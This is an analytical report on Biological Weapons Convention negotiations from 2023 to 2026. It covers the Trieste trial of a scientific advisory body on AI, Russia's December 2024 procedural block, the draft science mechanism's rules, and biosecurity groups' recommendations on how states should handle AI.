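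Even so, the Working Group held 34 meetings and 13 panel discussions over the year, and received 46 working papers. More than 430 delegates from about 120 states parties took part, according to figures Damico gave the annual Meeting of States Parties the following week (Guthrie, 2023).

That meeting, from 11 to 13 December, was supposed to oversee the group's work. On Monday delegates adopted an agenda and heard Damico's oral report. The Russian delegation spoke to confirm that no discussion would follow, and none did. Two days later delegates adopted what Guthrie (2023) called "a very thin report", which included the dates for the 2024 meetings. UNODA also lists the secretariat's annual report and a report on bringing more countries into the treaty among the documents, but delegates did not discuss either in substance.

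Russia's procedural objections had prevented it. Guthrie (2024) attributed much of the trouble to the wider political situation. Russia has argued that observers should not criticise states parties' positions in official proceedings or documents, and it has objected to comments by NATO and the EU.

The dispute affected anyone who hoped to raise AI from outside government, though it was not about AI. Non-governmental groups also attend as observers, and Russia had already complained in August that some of their statements at the Review Conference were "politicized". Because of the quarrel over who could speak, the states parties lost their only annual chance to discuss the Working Group's progress at a political level. They did agree on the dates that the Review Conference had left the annual meeting to set, so the Working Group could continue in 2024.

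## The 2024 trial of a scientific advisory body on AI and the failed December package

In February 2024, while the states parties were still discussing what a science mechanism for the BWC might look like, 38 scientists from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, to try one out. They acted as a scientific advisory body, with AI as their test question. That December the Working Group came close to recommending that states create such a body, but Russia stopped the talks on the second-last evening of the session.

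### Scientists play the advisory body

The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, organised the trial with the US National Academies. It wanted to test the "hybrid" that many delegations favoured, in which a large open body looks at a subject first and a small expert body then examines it in depth. The IAP's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) explains that the organisers had planned a single meeting before they realised that a hybrid needed two.

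The large body met online on 14 November 2023. More than 75 experts from 40 countries took part, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Towards a Scientific Advisory Body for the Biological Weapons Convention*. The organisers ran the same agenda twice that day so that people in distant time zones could join. They chose AI because it had attracted much attention in 2023, and kept the topic broad so that the large body could narrow it for the second group.

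The small body met in Trieste on 27 and 28 February. The organisers recruited its members through the academies, states parties and their own contacts. They put scientific credentials ahead of nationality but tried to balance regions, gender and career stage. Participants had personal name tags, as a reminder that they did not represent their countries.

Peter McGrath of IAP chaired the group. His vice-chairs included Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, who had co-written the 2022 commentary on AI-generated toxic molecules, and Peter Ahabwe, a Ugandan health official. One of the two rapporteurs came from the Pasteur Institute of Iran. Jonathan Forman of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States played the "science advisor", the official who would turn the experts' discussion into a report for the states parties. He drafted the report overnight, and the group reviewed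 it the next day. IAP thought an established body would need about a month for this.

The meeting opened with three briefings. Gunnar Jeremias of the University of Hamburg covered AI and the treaty, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria described South African tools for monitoring pests and disease, and Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham explained what current models could and could not do. After a general discussion, the participants split into two groups that answered the same four questions, then reported back. Two of the questions were about how AI might help or harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and two were about how it might help or harm security. Nobody could attribute a remark to a speaker, so the published account does not show who disagreed with whom.

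### What the scientists concluded about AI

The participants thought both language models and biological design tools were highly relevant to the treaty. They singled out AI-assisted protein design because a tool for designing protein drugs might also help someone design a toxin or a prion (a misfolded protein that causes disease). They also thought AI might help someone redesign a known pathogen to cross between species. These points appear in *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024), the InterAcademy Partnership report that developed from Forman's draft.

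They gave several reasons to temper these fears. Anyone with an AI-generated design would still have to make it in a laboratory. Models also make errors, with no sign of which outputs are wrong. No one had reported a concrete attempt to make a biological weapon with AI. Protein design tools could not yet design anything as complex as a virus.

Later reports of AI-designed viruses suggest that this last limit has since weakened. The participants had expected some limits to ease with time and wanted a continuous review of AI, perhaps as a standing item on an advisory body's agenda.

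The participants said AI could give earlier warning of outbreaks, speed up the development of vaccines and drugs, and help screen DNA orders. Some uses would serve the treaty directly. If states agreed to put their confidence-building reports in a common digital space, for example, AI could help summarise them. It might also spot patterns that suggest secret purchases of equipment, but the participants doubted that it could determine intent, which is a serious limit because the treaty's ban depends on purpose.

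The participants disagreed mainly over how much AI mattered. Some experts saw it as a potential "game-changer" that would make biological weapons easier, faster and cheaper to create. Others worried that the focus on AI would distract governments from traditional biological threats, which might be easier for an attacker to use. Participants also worried that too much regulation might damage biosecurity, and that tighter control of access might keep useful tools from other countries, the same concern as in the Article X dispute.

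The participants suggested both that AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, by helping them share information, and that it could widen the gap. According to the report, this contradiction arose because the hopeful discussion had left out the money and expertise a country needs to use the tools.

The Trieste group named protein design as a priority area but did not estimate the size of the risk or assess particular models. Much of its report is an unranked list that includes toxin design, DNA screening and neurochips. The group considered neurochips, which are devices that record brain signals, a possible emerging risk. The participants thought that someone should now set priorities.

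### A record without recommendations

The exercise "did not attempt to formulate recommendations", and IAP did not explain why. The most likely reason is that the exercise was meant to test a procedure, with AI only as the example. The participants also had just two days to discuss a very broad subject. They repeatedly suggested leaving the details to a temporary working group, and IAP notes that such groups usually develop guidance and recommendations.

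The report still makes some proposals, though in softer language. Besides the continuous review and the temporary group, the participants favoured a primer on AI for the states parties, with definitions, examples and an explanation of what it takes to turn a digital design into physical material. The primer was probably their most useful idea for small delegations with no technical staff.

Leaving out recommendations made the text easier to accept. The participants approved a preliminary version as an accurate record of their discussion, without having to agree on what governments should do. Such a record could include both the claim that AI changes everything and the claim that it is a distraction. To recommend spending money on one threat before another, the participants would have had to choose between those claims.

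### A test without governments

The InterAcademy Partnership called the trial "compelling evidence" that a hybrid body was feasible and beneficial. The trial showed that scientists from very different countries, including Iran and the United States, can discuss AI and biological weapons together and accept a common text within two days. It also showed the organisers that such a body would need, among other things, experts from outside the life sciences and help with visas.

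The case for having two bodies is weaker. IAP concluded that the hybrid was more than a political compromise, because the large body would refine a topic before the small one examined it. But the online meeting discussed the benefits and risks of AI for biosecurity, and the Trieste meeting took up almost the same question, with international cooperation added. IAP reported that the Trieste breakout groups raised many of the same issues as the first meeting. The trial did not compare the hybrid with a single committee, and the organisers were judging their own exercise.

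No government had anything at stake in Trieste. IAP chose the topic, the members and the chair, but states would argue over all three in a real body. Diplomats could attend as observers, but they did not have to defend a national position or pay for anything. A finding that protein design tools need controls might upset a country that has a large biotechnology industry or already faces export restrictions. The trial could not show whether such a country would block the finding, or whether governments would act on the advice.

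### How the report reached Geneva

IAP presented its findings to diplomats twice in 2024. On 25 April its executive director, Ourania Kosti, did so at a webinar organised with UNIDIR and the Friends of the Chair, the diplomats and officials who guide the Working Group's talks on each topic. A Brazilian diplomat opened the event and Ahabwe closed it, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Releases Meeting Report*.

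The second presentation was a lunchtime side event at the Palais des Nations on 11 December, during the Fifth Session. The InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC* reports that 26 people attended in person, including some from China, India, Pakistan and the EU, and more than 50 attended online. The speakers focused on the case for a scientific advisory body, and AI was mainly the example that IAP had used to test it. Representatives of Iran and Pakistan asked questions about the proposed body.

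Guthrie's daily accounts of the August and December sessions, collected in CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024), do not mention the report, and there is no sign that a delegation cited it in the negotiation. Personal links probably mattered more than citations. By August 2024 Ahabwe and Ljupčo Gjorgjinski, who spoke at the December side event, were among the Friends of the Chair for science, so the people drafting the mechanism knew about the trial. But it is hard to credit the trial with the design, because IAP had borrowed the hybrid from the states' own proposals.

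The side event was also poorly timed. It came the day after the Working Group's plenary debate on the science mechanism and the day before Russia halted the talks.

### August 2024: a debate about the mechanism

The Fourth Session met from 19 to 23 August 2024 under a new chair, Frederico Meyer. He replaced Flávio Damico because Brazil had made Damico its ambassador to Ecuador. Meyer asked delegates not to waste time on the customary thanks, and they applauded.

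Delegates discussed science on parts of two days. The United Kingdom submitted the only working paper on the subject, WP.6, which UNODA lists as "Examples of advancements in Science and Technology" relevant to the treaty and worthy of review. Most of the debate was about the mechanism. Guthrie's summary of the debate does not mention AI, which had been a standard example a year earlier, although he used it as an example again in his preview.

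Delegates had moved closer together on the mechanism. Fewer insisted on either a small panel or an open body, because the hybrid gave most of them what they wanted. More of them wanted the mechanism's reports to include minority opinions, so that experts could disagree about a subject like AI without blocking the whole text. One suggestion was to set up the mechanism for an initial period and then renew it, but some delegates warned in the corridors that a state could later block the renewal to win concessions.

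To set up the mechanism, many delegations wanted the Working Group to agree on a text that a Special Conference could adopt before the 2027 Review Conference. Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, called for an "early harvest" in 2025. He reminded delegates that the 2022 conference had urged the group to finish quickly because the world was just coming out of a pandemic, and that it had given the two mechanisms separate paragraphs.

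### Building the December package

Meyer turned this idea into a formal proposal. At a retreat in Montreux on 21 and 22 November, he suggested setting up the science and cooperation mechanisms with provisional mandates. Their work could then inform the slower talks on compliance and verification. He had to include both mechanisms because neither was likely to pass without the other.

The Fifth Session opened on 2 December. Meyer repeated the proposal and thanked delegations for their positive response, but warned that a Special Conference would need something substantial to adopt. A simple majority of states parties could call one, but its decisions would need consensus. Russia objected to letting the EU submit its views as official documents. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) nevertheless lists an EU paper, WP.17, as the session's one relevant paper on science.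 The CBW Events reports on the session record no discussion of AI.

The chair's draft reached delegates over the weekend of 7–8 December. It contained a decision to create each mechanism, with terms of reference attached. The science mechanism would have a Review Group open to all states parties and a Reporting Committee of 25 experts. Meyer introduced the draft on Monday and told delegates that the "time for restating positions on the mechanisms is over", but many were still waiting for instructions from their capitals.

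Most of the delegations that spoke about the cooperation mechanism that day wanted to adopt it promptly, but they had more left to settle on it, including whether countries receiving help should share the cost. The science mechanism was further along, and Tuesday's debate on it lasted little more than an hour. Several of the 13 speakers backed the chair's proposal. Others asked how states would choose the 25 experts without political bias, and some feared that countries with no suitable experts to nominate would go unheard. IAP had avoided this problem in Trieste by choosing the experts itself.

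Iran warned that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed." Meyer circulated a new version on Wednesday afternoon, and a small group negotiated in private on Thursday. Delegates received three replacement paragraphs that afternoon and expected to work late into the night.

### Russia's reading of the mandate

On Thursday evening, 12 December, Russia stopped the talks with an argument about whether paragraph 16 of the 2022 decisions applied to paragraphs 18 and 19, which deal with the two mechanisms. Because the meeting was closed, Guthrie could give only a brief account of the intervention. Meyer, who strongly disagreed with it, told delegates the next morning that it meant they would have to finish every item on the agenda before the mechanisms could start.

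There are some reasons to take all the topics together. The 2022 conference gave them to a single group, and a state that mainly wants a binding agreement on verification might fear that others would lose interest in it once they had the mechanisms they wanted. Iran had openly taken a similar position two days earlier.

The two paragraphs give this reading little support, though, because neither contains a condition about the other topics. The group's schedule, which Russia and the other states adopted by consensus in 2023, set aside days for the mechanisms only in 2023 and 2024. Guthrie took this as a sign that states expected to settle the basic details by then. Bencini, who presided over the conference that adopted the paragraphs, also rejected Russia's interpretation.

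Russia's timing made other delegations more suspicious. Meyer had been promoting the proposal since November, and many wanted to know why Russia had objected only on the second-to-last day. Guthrie considered Iran's position substantive but thought Russia appeared to be using procedure to prevent discussion. None of Russia's usual allies publicly endorsed its action.

On Friday Meyer gave what Guthrie called the most furious speech he had seen in international diplomacy. He warned that mechanisms delayed in this way would "at best – be born old", and that developing countries would suffer most. He ended by apologising to the delegates for having thought the devil was only in the details, when it had found its way into the room.

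Nearly 40 interventions followed, many of them expressing regret. France had prepared a declaration for states that wanted to call a Special Conference anyway. By custom, delegations do not name a state that objected in informal talks, so Belgium asked the objector to identify itself. Meyer closed the session soon afterwards. Russia later claimed to have raised its nameplate before the gavel fell. The group did not adopt even a procedural report. In its account, UNODA mentions only an objection by "one State party".

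### The annual meeting and the reply in WP.21

The Meeting of States Parties began the following Monday, 16 December, without a chair because each of the three groups that take turns nominating one had declined. After informal consultations, Yuri Sterk of Bulgaria agreed to chair the meeting solely to get its report adopted. Delegates set the dates for 2025 so that the secretariat could book rooms, and finished at half past three. They held no general debate and, by Guthrie's calculation, used about 25 minutes of plenary time in a meeting scheduled for three days.

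Supporters of the package therefore had to reply to Russia in writing. Thirty-nine states sponsored a working paper, WP.21, that gave their own interpretation of the mandate and how it applied to a Special Conference and the two mechanisms. Most of the sponsors were European, and the others included the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Samoa and Timor-Leste. The list in CBW Events has no African or Latin American sponsors, although the package had support well beyond Europe.

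Calling a Special Conference would have required the support of 94 of the 187 states parties at the time. Even then, Russia could have blocked the result by refusing consensus. The treaty's rules of procedure allow a vote, but states parties had never held one, and most were reluctant to start because they might be outvoted next time. They did not call the conference, but they agreed that Meyer, whose term ended that December, should stay on as chair for 2025.

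## The proposed science and technology mechanism and how it would handle AI

Russia's objection in December 2024 delayed the science and technology mechanism, but delegations kept revising its rules and had provisionally agreed on most of them by the end of August 2026. The rules do not guarantee that the mechanism would cover AI. States would have to choose it as a subject, and they still disagree about how to do that between Review Conferences.

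The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which Meyer submitted that October, sets out the full mechanism. Delegations then worked through a series of revisions. CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group* lists the latest, Rev.7, as dated 27 August 2026. Meeting transcripts and Guthrie's daily reports show how delegates changed several of the October rules.

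### Two standing bodies and some temporary ones

The Review Group would be open to all states parties, and each could nominate one expert in a relevant field. It would meet in Geneva for four days a year and make a first, broad review of its assigned topics. A state with no expert in the group could send an observer and submit views in writing.

The Reporting Committee would have up to 25 experts. Under the October draft, they would take up the same topics after the Review Group and write a report with findings and recommendations. They would meet twice a year for three days each time. Six days is very little time for a subject like AI, so it matters that delegates agreed in August to let the Committee also meet informally online as often as necessary. Russia had proposed deleting the paragraph that allowed this, and South Korea objected.

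Much of the detailed work on AI would probably fall to a temporary working group of no more than 15 people, which could include experts from outside the two standing bodies. A committee of 25 that has to cover microbiology, medicine, agriculture and engineering may have only one or two members who understand AI models. But a temporary group would be hard to start. According to the October draft, the Committee would recommend the group, the mechanism's chair would propose it to the states, and the states would approve it by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. The group would also need money, and the states would then have to approve its members by a second silence procedure. A single government could probably stop the group by objecting during either procedure.

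States' regular contributions would pay for the standing meetings and for Committee members' participation, so an expert from a poor country could serve on the Committee at no cost to that country's government. The October draft includes no similar commitment for experts in the Review Group, so some states might still be unable to afford to send anyone to it.

The draft is less clear about staff. One annex would add three posts to the secretariat to support the science mechanism alone. Another would add three posts to support the science mechanism, the cooperation mechanism and other new tasks. The secretariat would have seven people under the second version, and it seems unlikely that all three new staff would work on science.

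The mechanism could only advise. The October draft bars it from making policy decisions, so even a unanimous finding that a kind of AI model was dangerous would not oblige any government to act.

### What delegates had agreed by the end of August 2026

The table combines decisions from the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group* (an automatic transcript from 18 August), later transcripts, and reports by CBW Events. All agreements are *ad referendum*, so they lapse if the whole report fails.

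| Subject | Provisionally agreed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | The Review Group discusses topics assigned by the Review Conference and any others that states parties approve | How states would approve a topic between conferences |
| Annual reports | The Review Group reports to states parties every year, and the Review Conference receives a five-year compilation | What the annual Meeting of States Parties may do with a report |
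| Reporting Committee | Most of the text on its composition and on replacing members | Whether to include the words "by consensus" |
| Choice of experts | Experts serve in their own capacity | Wording on geography and gender |
| Chair and two vice-chairs | Most of the paragraph on their appointment | Two bracketed passages, one of them about consensus |
| Temporary working groups | The paragraph on creating them for a specific time | Nothing reported |
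| Conflicts of interest | Nothing | Whether experts should have to declare them |
| Renewal | The Review Conference reviews the mechanism and decides whether to continue it | Whether to include the words "by consensus" |

The words "by consensus" come up again because Meyer had postponed the issue. The British delegation thought they were unnecessary in the renewal paragraph because the Review Conference would follow its own rules of procedure anyway. Russia wanted to keep them to prevent differing interpretations in future, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning's meeting.

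Under the October draft, both expert bodies would also adopt their reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". An expert who thought AI was a distraction from ordinary pathogens could have that view included alongside the majority's. But members would still have to accept the report as a whole, and the draft provides no other way to adopt it if one refuses.

### How AI could become a topic

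Under the October draft, a Review Conference or Special Conference would choose broad themes by consensus. The annual Meeting of States Parties could then assign narrower topics within a theme. For example, if the 2027 conference chose the computer-aided design of biological material as a theme, the 2028 meeting could ask the experts to look at AI-designed genomes.

Delegates agreed on a different formula on the morning of 21 August 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. The Review Group would take up the topics assigned by the Review Conference, plus any additional topic approved by the states parties. This would let states add AI later if the 2027 conference leaves it out, but they have not settled whether the annual meeting could approve a topic. If it can't, and nobody finds another procedure, a topic left out in 2027 may have to wait until 2032.

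The October draft would let the experts propose topics and add items to their own body's agenda, as long as the items fall within its mandate. A member could therefore raise AI during a review of vaccines or DNA synthesis, which would probably produce a few paragraphs on AI in a report about something else.

### Who would serve, and who might employ them

The October draft would draw the Reporting Committee from "research institutions, universities, biological industry companies, and defence and military organisations". The list does not include AI developers. A firm that designs proteins with AI would probably count as biological industry, but one that makes language models probably would not. The draft also gives preference to people familiar with how states carry out the treaty, and few AI researchers are. States could still nominate a computer scientist from a university, and a temporary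 group could invite specialists from industry. But the Committee could easily have no member who has built or tested a leading AI model.

States argued longer about the experts' nationality. The draft discussed in August included bracketed text about equitable geographical distribution and gender balance. Niger wanted the membership to reflect "equitable geographical representation", because the existing wording required only an effort to achieve it. African, Latin American and Asian delegations supported the change. The United States preferred to remove all the bracketed wording and did not join the consensus. According to the United Nations transcript, a Ugandan delegate said on the last afternoon that his country had so many disease outbreaks that he would be shocked if experts discussed them without anyone from the places affected. The same argument applies to AI, because experts from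 countries that build the models may look mainly for misuse, while those from countries that import them may first notice that a safeguard has blocked access to a useful tool.

The dispute over conflicts of interest could affect AI more directly, because many of the leading experts on advanced models work for, or receive money from, the companies that sell them. Delegates were discussing a paragraph under which each expert would declare any activity that could affect their impartiality. Meyer kept asking what would happen if an expert lied, and whether others would blame the expert or the government that had nominated them.

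Russia saw no need for the paragraph on conflicts of interest. It thought governments should consider such conflicts when they choose an expert, and warned that other states could use groundless accusations to block the work. Cuba said nobody could verify experts' declarations. But a Canadian delegate with a scientific background said researchers make such declarations routinely and that a conflict does not disqualify them. The United States said experienced people often have conflicts, and that governments should know about them when they weigh the advice. India suggested a voluntary declaration made in good faith.

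The supporters have the better argument, at least for AI, because a declaration can be useful without a penalty. A delegate who reads that a model's safeguards work well should know whether the author has shares in the company that made it. Guthrie, who has made such declarations himself, wrote that an inaccurate one could damage an expert's reputation and future funding. Under the October draft, an expert might also have had to withdraw from a discussion, and the chair and vice-chairs could have dismissed members who broke a code of conduct. Germany told the August meeting that delegates had since deleted earlier wording on consequences.

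### Why states settled on a hybrid, and what they still argue about

*Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC* (Revill, 2023) set out three options for a science body: limited participation, open participation and a hybrid of the two. Delegations had been choosing between the first two since before the 2022 conference, but supporters of each would not accept a weakness in the other.

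Most states would have no national on a small panel, and some would suspect that it spoke for the countries with the most laboratories. An open body could have 189 members, many with little time or background for a given subject, and its debates might come to resemble the diplomatic ones. In August 2026 France argued for protecting the experts' independence so that they would not simply repeat national positions from the negotiations.

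The hybrid won support because it offered a committee of 25 to states that wanted expertise and a seat in the Review Group to states that wanted equal participation. The proposed cooperation mechanism similarly has a small body and a large one. Some delegations wanted more states and donors to attend the small body's meetings, but Australia replied that this would recreate the large group inside the small one.

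The compromise did not settle which body would write the final advice. In the October draft, the Review Group would write first and the Committee second, and both texts would then go to the annual meeting, so the final advice would have been the Committee's. In August, Iran argued for the opposite order, in which the Committee would report to the Review Group, and the Review Group would send its own advice to the Review Conference. Russia wanted the Review Conference to consider the reports because Article XII gives that conference the task of reviewing new science.

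Britain objected that a mechanism meant to advise on emerging science would lose much of its value if it held five annual reports for one conference. Singapore, Germany and Panama also wanted yearly reporting. The next day a small group chaired by Pakistan reached the compromise in the table, under which the Review Group would report to states every year and the Review Conference would get a compilation.

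The deal keeps the advice annual, which is valuable for a subject that changes as fast as AI. It also appears to give Iran much of what it wanted, since the report to governments would come from the body where every government has a nominee. If the Committee found that some AI design tools needed access controls, a nominee from a state that opposes export controls could try to soften the finding before it went further. The agreed right to record minority views, if it survives, would limit the damage.

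In both versions of scientific advice, governments set a question, experts answer it, and governments decide what to do. With AI, governments may not know what to ask until a specialist has shown them what the models can do, and the answer may raise a different question. Guthrie noted after the August session that legalistic talks about wording had replaced earlier discussions of what scientific advice is for. He thought it might be productive to remind delegates of those ideas before December. On 20 and 21 August, the UN's disarmament research institute and the treaty's secretariat held two discussions alongside the session, partly about how to design a lasting advisory mechanism, according to UNIDIR (2026).

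### AI is not named in the October draft

The 33-page October 2025 draft does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". No delegation appears to have proposed adding them during the August 2026 debates on the mechanism, although Meyer opened the session by talking about AI-designed viruses.

The draft's closest wording to AI is in its general recommendations on science, which are separate from the rules of the mechanism. The recommendations encourage states to monitor "emerging and converging technologies", to use horizon scanning (the systematic search for early signs of new technology), and to consider their own circumstances when making national rules against misuse. This wording covers AI, but also gene editing, automated laboratories and much else. All of these steps would be voluntary.

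The mechanism's list of tasks covers developments that could pose a significant risk or bring a significant benefit, and it ends with any other scientific and technological developments relevant to the treaty. Two other entries are limited to the life sciences and biotechnology. A government might argue that a general language model belongs to neither field and should be kept out of the discussion, but the final entry would make that a weak case.

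### Should the text name it?

People who favour "technology-agnostic" wording, which covers new science in general without naming any technology, can point to Article I of the treaty. Its drafters in the early 1970s could not have listed genome editing or protein design models, and they didn't need to. A list might have done harm, since a state could have claimed that anything missing from it was allowed.

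A list of technologies would have become outdated quickly. If states had written permanent rules for a science body in 2018, when genome editing was their special topic, they might well have listed genome editing and left out AI, which was a standard example in their debates by 2023.

Naming specific documents or technologies also takes up negotiating time. The draft does name the Tianjin guidelines for scientists, and in August 2026 delegates were still arguing about how to refer to them. The United States wanted to delete the sentence, Iran wanted to "take note" of the guidelines, and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". A paragraph on AI could easily start a longer dispute, because more governments have commercial interests at stake.

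The counterargument is that states can postpone a subject that the text does not name. The last entry in the mechanism's list of tasks would leave AI in much the same position as in 2019, when it came up under "any other" developments. A state could delay discussion of AI without openly opposing it by proposing one of many other topics, since the Review Group would cover few themes and meet for only four days a year.

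The comparison with Article I is also weaker than it seems. The ban works without a list because a new toxin made for hostile use is illegal from the day somebody makes it, but the experts will discuss AI only if somebody puts it on the agenda.

The two sides may be arguing about different documents, since the permanent rules can stay general while a separate decision names AI as a theme for a few years, after which states choose another. Some biosecurity groups have asked for AI to be the first theme. That would not require changing the permanent rules, but it would require consensus at the 2027 conference, so the general wording is a good choice only if states then agree to use it for AI.

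### A question about AI-designed genomes, from 2027 to 2032

Suppose a government wants to know whether AI-designed genomes could get past safeguards that look for known pathogens, and what states should do about it. States had not set dates for the Tenth Review Conference by August 2026, so the calendar below assumes that it lasts three weeks and ends on 17 December 2027, about the same time of year as in 2022. It also assumes that the conference creates the mechanism, makes AI-designed genomes a theme, appoints the Committee before it closes and invites nominations for the Review Group the same day.

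| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2027 | Review Conference chooses the theme | Assumed |
| 15 February 2028 | Governments finish naming experts to the Review Group | 60 days, agreed in August 2026 |
| By 16 March 2028 | Review Group meets for four days | Within 90 days, October 2025 draft |
| May and September 2028 | Reporting Committee meets for three days each time | Two meetings in the October draft; months assumed |
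| December 2028 | First report reaches the annual Meeting of States Parties | October draft |
| Late 2032 | Eleventh Review Conference receives the compilation and can decide | Year expected; month assumed |

The first answer would take about a year if nothing went wrong, but small delays are easy to foresee. For example, the October draft has the secretariat make the list of experts available 45 days before the Review Group meets, so if some governments used all of their 60 days, the first meeting could not take place until 31 March.

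The August compromise on reporting could cause a longer delay. If the Committee's findings have to pass through the Review Group, and the group considers them only at its regular meeting in early 2029, the annual meeting might not see them until December 2029. On 18 August, Germany warned that the Committee might meet after the Review Group and before the Review Conference, leaving the group no chance to consider the report. An extra online meeting could fix this.

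The next step depends on the annual meeting's powers, which are disputed. Suppose the experts recommend that companies that make DNA screen orders by what a sequence does as well as by its resemblance to known pathogens. If the annual meeting could adopt such a recommendation, states might do so in December 2028 or 2029. If it could only take note of the report, they would have to call a Special Conference or wait until 2032, five years after they asked the question. Governments would then still have to put the decision into national law, though any of them could act on the published advice without waiting for the others.

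In 2025 and 2026 the leading AI companies often released a new flagship model within months of the last. If a company released one every six months, it would release two between the choice of theme and a report in December 2028, and ten before the end of 2032. A closer comparison is the thirty months between the Trieste meeting, where scientists thought AI-designed viruses were still out of reach, and Meyer's remarks about them in August 2026. Two such periods would fit between the 2027 and 2032 conferences.

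The experts would not need to assess every model, however. An annual report could usefully answer whether screening should depend on lists of known pathogens, even if its examples were a year old, because that question changes more slowly than the models do. The mechanism looks fast enough to inform governments about AI, but much too slow to guide decisions about a particular model.

The 2032 conference would also have to decide whether to keep the mechanism. If the words "by consensus" stay in the renewal paragraph, as Russia wants, a single state that disliked the experts' advice on AI could block the mechanism's renewal.

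## What biosecurity groups told delegates in 2025 and 2026, and what they asked for

Between August 2025 and February 2026, delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention could attend at least five events devoted to AI. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made the most specific request: that the proposed science mechanism study AI and the life sciences first. None of the listed speakers at these events worked for a company that builds leading AI models.

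### From a call to action to practical tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, scheduled its AI side event for lunchtime on 13 August 2025, the day the Working Group began a two-day debate on science. NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) lists three speakers: Ayodotun Bobadoye of the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium, Nikki Teran of Emerging Technology Solutions, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. They were to discuss a recent statement by the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI set up to bring together experts, policymakers and companies. "AIxBio" commonly refers to the overlap between AI and biology. In the statement, the forum called on governments, industry, scientists and funders to protect biology against misuse, but NTI's announcement did not link this call to any passage in the Working Group's draft.

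There is no record of how delegates responded. According to CBW Events, some delegates warned in the plenary debate against naming particular technologies in the chair's text, and by lunchtime on the second day nobody else wanted to speak about science. NTI's other event that month was the launch of a report on transparency in bioscience, which covered how states could collect and analyse data to build confidence that others were complying with the treaty (NTI, 2025).

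On 26 November, twelve days before the December negotiating session, UNIDIR held an online briefing on AI-driven biological design tools, moderated by Clarissa Rios Rojas of the treaty's secretariat. UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) lists Nelson as a speaker alongside Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, Geoffrey Otim of SynBio Africa and Yensi Flores Bueso of University College Cork. They discussed what the tools could do, how people might misuse them and how governments were responding, then made recommendations.

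Much less is known about "AI and the BWC", the side event on the morning of 11 December. The United Nations timetable lists no organiser or speakers, and Guthrie's report on the day does not mention the event. It is therefore unclear what the organiser or speakers asked for, or whether an AI developer took part.

UNIDIR and the secretariat returned to AI on 5 February 2026, four days before the next session, with a briefing on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general models. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) lists four speakers: Friederike Grosse-Holz of the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under European law; Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute; Cecil Abungu of the University of Cambridge; and Tse again. The organisers wanted to discuss practical steps for the treaty and pass ideas to the Friends of the Chair on science.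 The topics included risk-based rules for AI and ways to preserve peaceful uses of biotechnology. UNIDIR's summary does not include any specific requests or report what delegates said.

A week later, the programme included a 90-minute lunchtime event whose title was the clearest sign that companies might attend, but the United Nations' *BWC Industry and AI* (2026) gives only the title, time and place. The event was well timed, because delegates spent most of that day negotiating the science mechanism. Guthrie's *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (CBW Events, 2026) reports those negotiations but does not mention the event.

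UNIDIR and the secretariat held two more discussions during the August 2026 session. On 20 August, speakers with experience of other scientific advisory bodies explained how those bodies choose priorities and deal with disagreement. They said that recording dissent openly can be more useful than forcing agreement, and that scientific advice has little effect until somebody puts it into terms diplomats can use.

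The second discussion was about tools that governments could already use or that researchers were developing. RAND presented a graded risk scale for AI biology tools, designed to identify the most dangerous capabilities early without restricting everything else. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) presented open-source tools that help DNA manufacturers screen orders for dangerous sequences. One covers more than fifty regulatory frameworks. According to UNIDIR, speakers thought such tools could help states carry out the treaty under Article IV. Within a year, the public message had moved from a general call to action towards practical measures that governments could try in their own countries.

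The last appeal before the final session came on 25 November 2026, when Khotcholava (2026) argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that measures must cover the full range of threats, from AI-enabled risks to attacks on agriculture and equipment.

Attendance figures for the AI events are not public, but the group of speakers was small, since Tse spoke at two of the three events whose speakers are known.

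### Nelson's proposal and the rest of the panel

UNIDIR's *Panelists’ Recommendations* sets out what Nelson, Otim and Zakaria asked for. The document is undated, but it very likely comes from the November briefing, because the three names match that panel.

Nelson's main recommendation was that states adopt the annex that creates the science mechanism and "explicitly mandate" that the mechanism's first broad theme be the convergence of AI and the life sciences. She wrote that "AI model updates happen in weeks, while our diplomatic cycles take years", and that states did not have time to set up the mechanism and then spend another year deciding what it should examine.

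The proposal fits the treaty's procedures well, because it would not add AI to the mechanism's permanent rules. It is also a request for an assessment, so a government can support it without accepting that AI is dangerous. But a delegation that cares more about vaccines or crop disease could fairly ask why AI should go first. Nelson's answer is that AI changes faster than other subjects, which is a good reason to start early.

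She made three other recommendations. The panel's remaining requests ranged from a common set of safety rules to a modest promise to share information.

| Panellist | Recommendation | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson | Count cloud computing and secure credits for using AI models as "equipment" that states can provide under the cooperation mechanism | A shortage of the necessary chips is a major barrier to equity |
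| Nelson | Add "professionals in artificial intelligence and computational biology" to the paragraph on voluntary codes of conduct | Many AI engineers have no biosecurity training |
| Nelson | Hold a digital exercise in which states use AI to detect simulated violations | It would test AI as a verification tool without the burden of a physical inspection |
| Otim | Consider a common safety framework for AI biodesign systems, aligned with the BWC | It would reduce the risk of misuse while giving the Global South access to safeguarded tools |
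| Zakaria | Share the mechanism's findings on AI design tools promptly and openly, to guide voluntary assistance | States that ask for help could find gaps in their national systems early |

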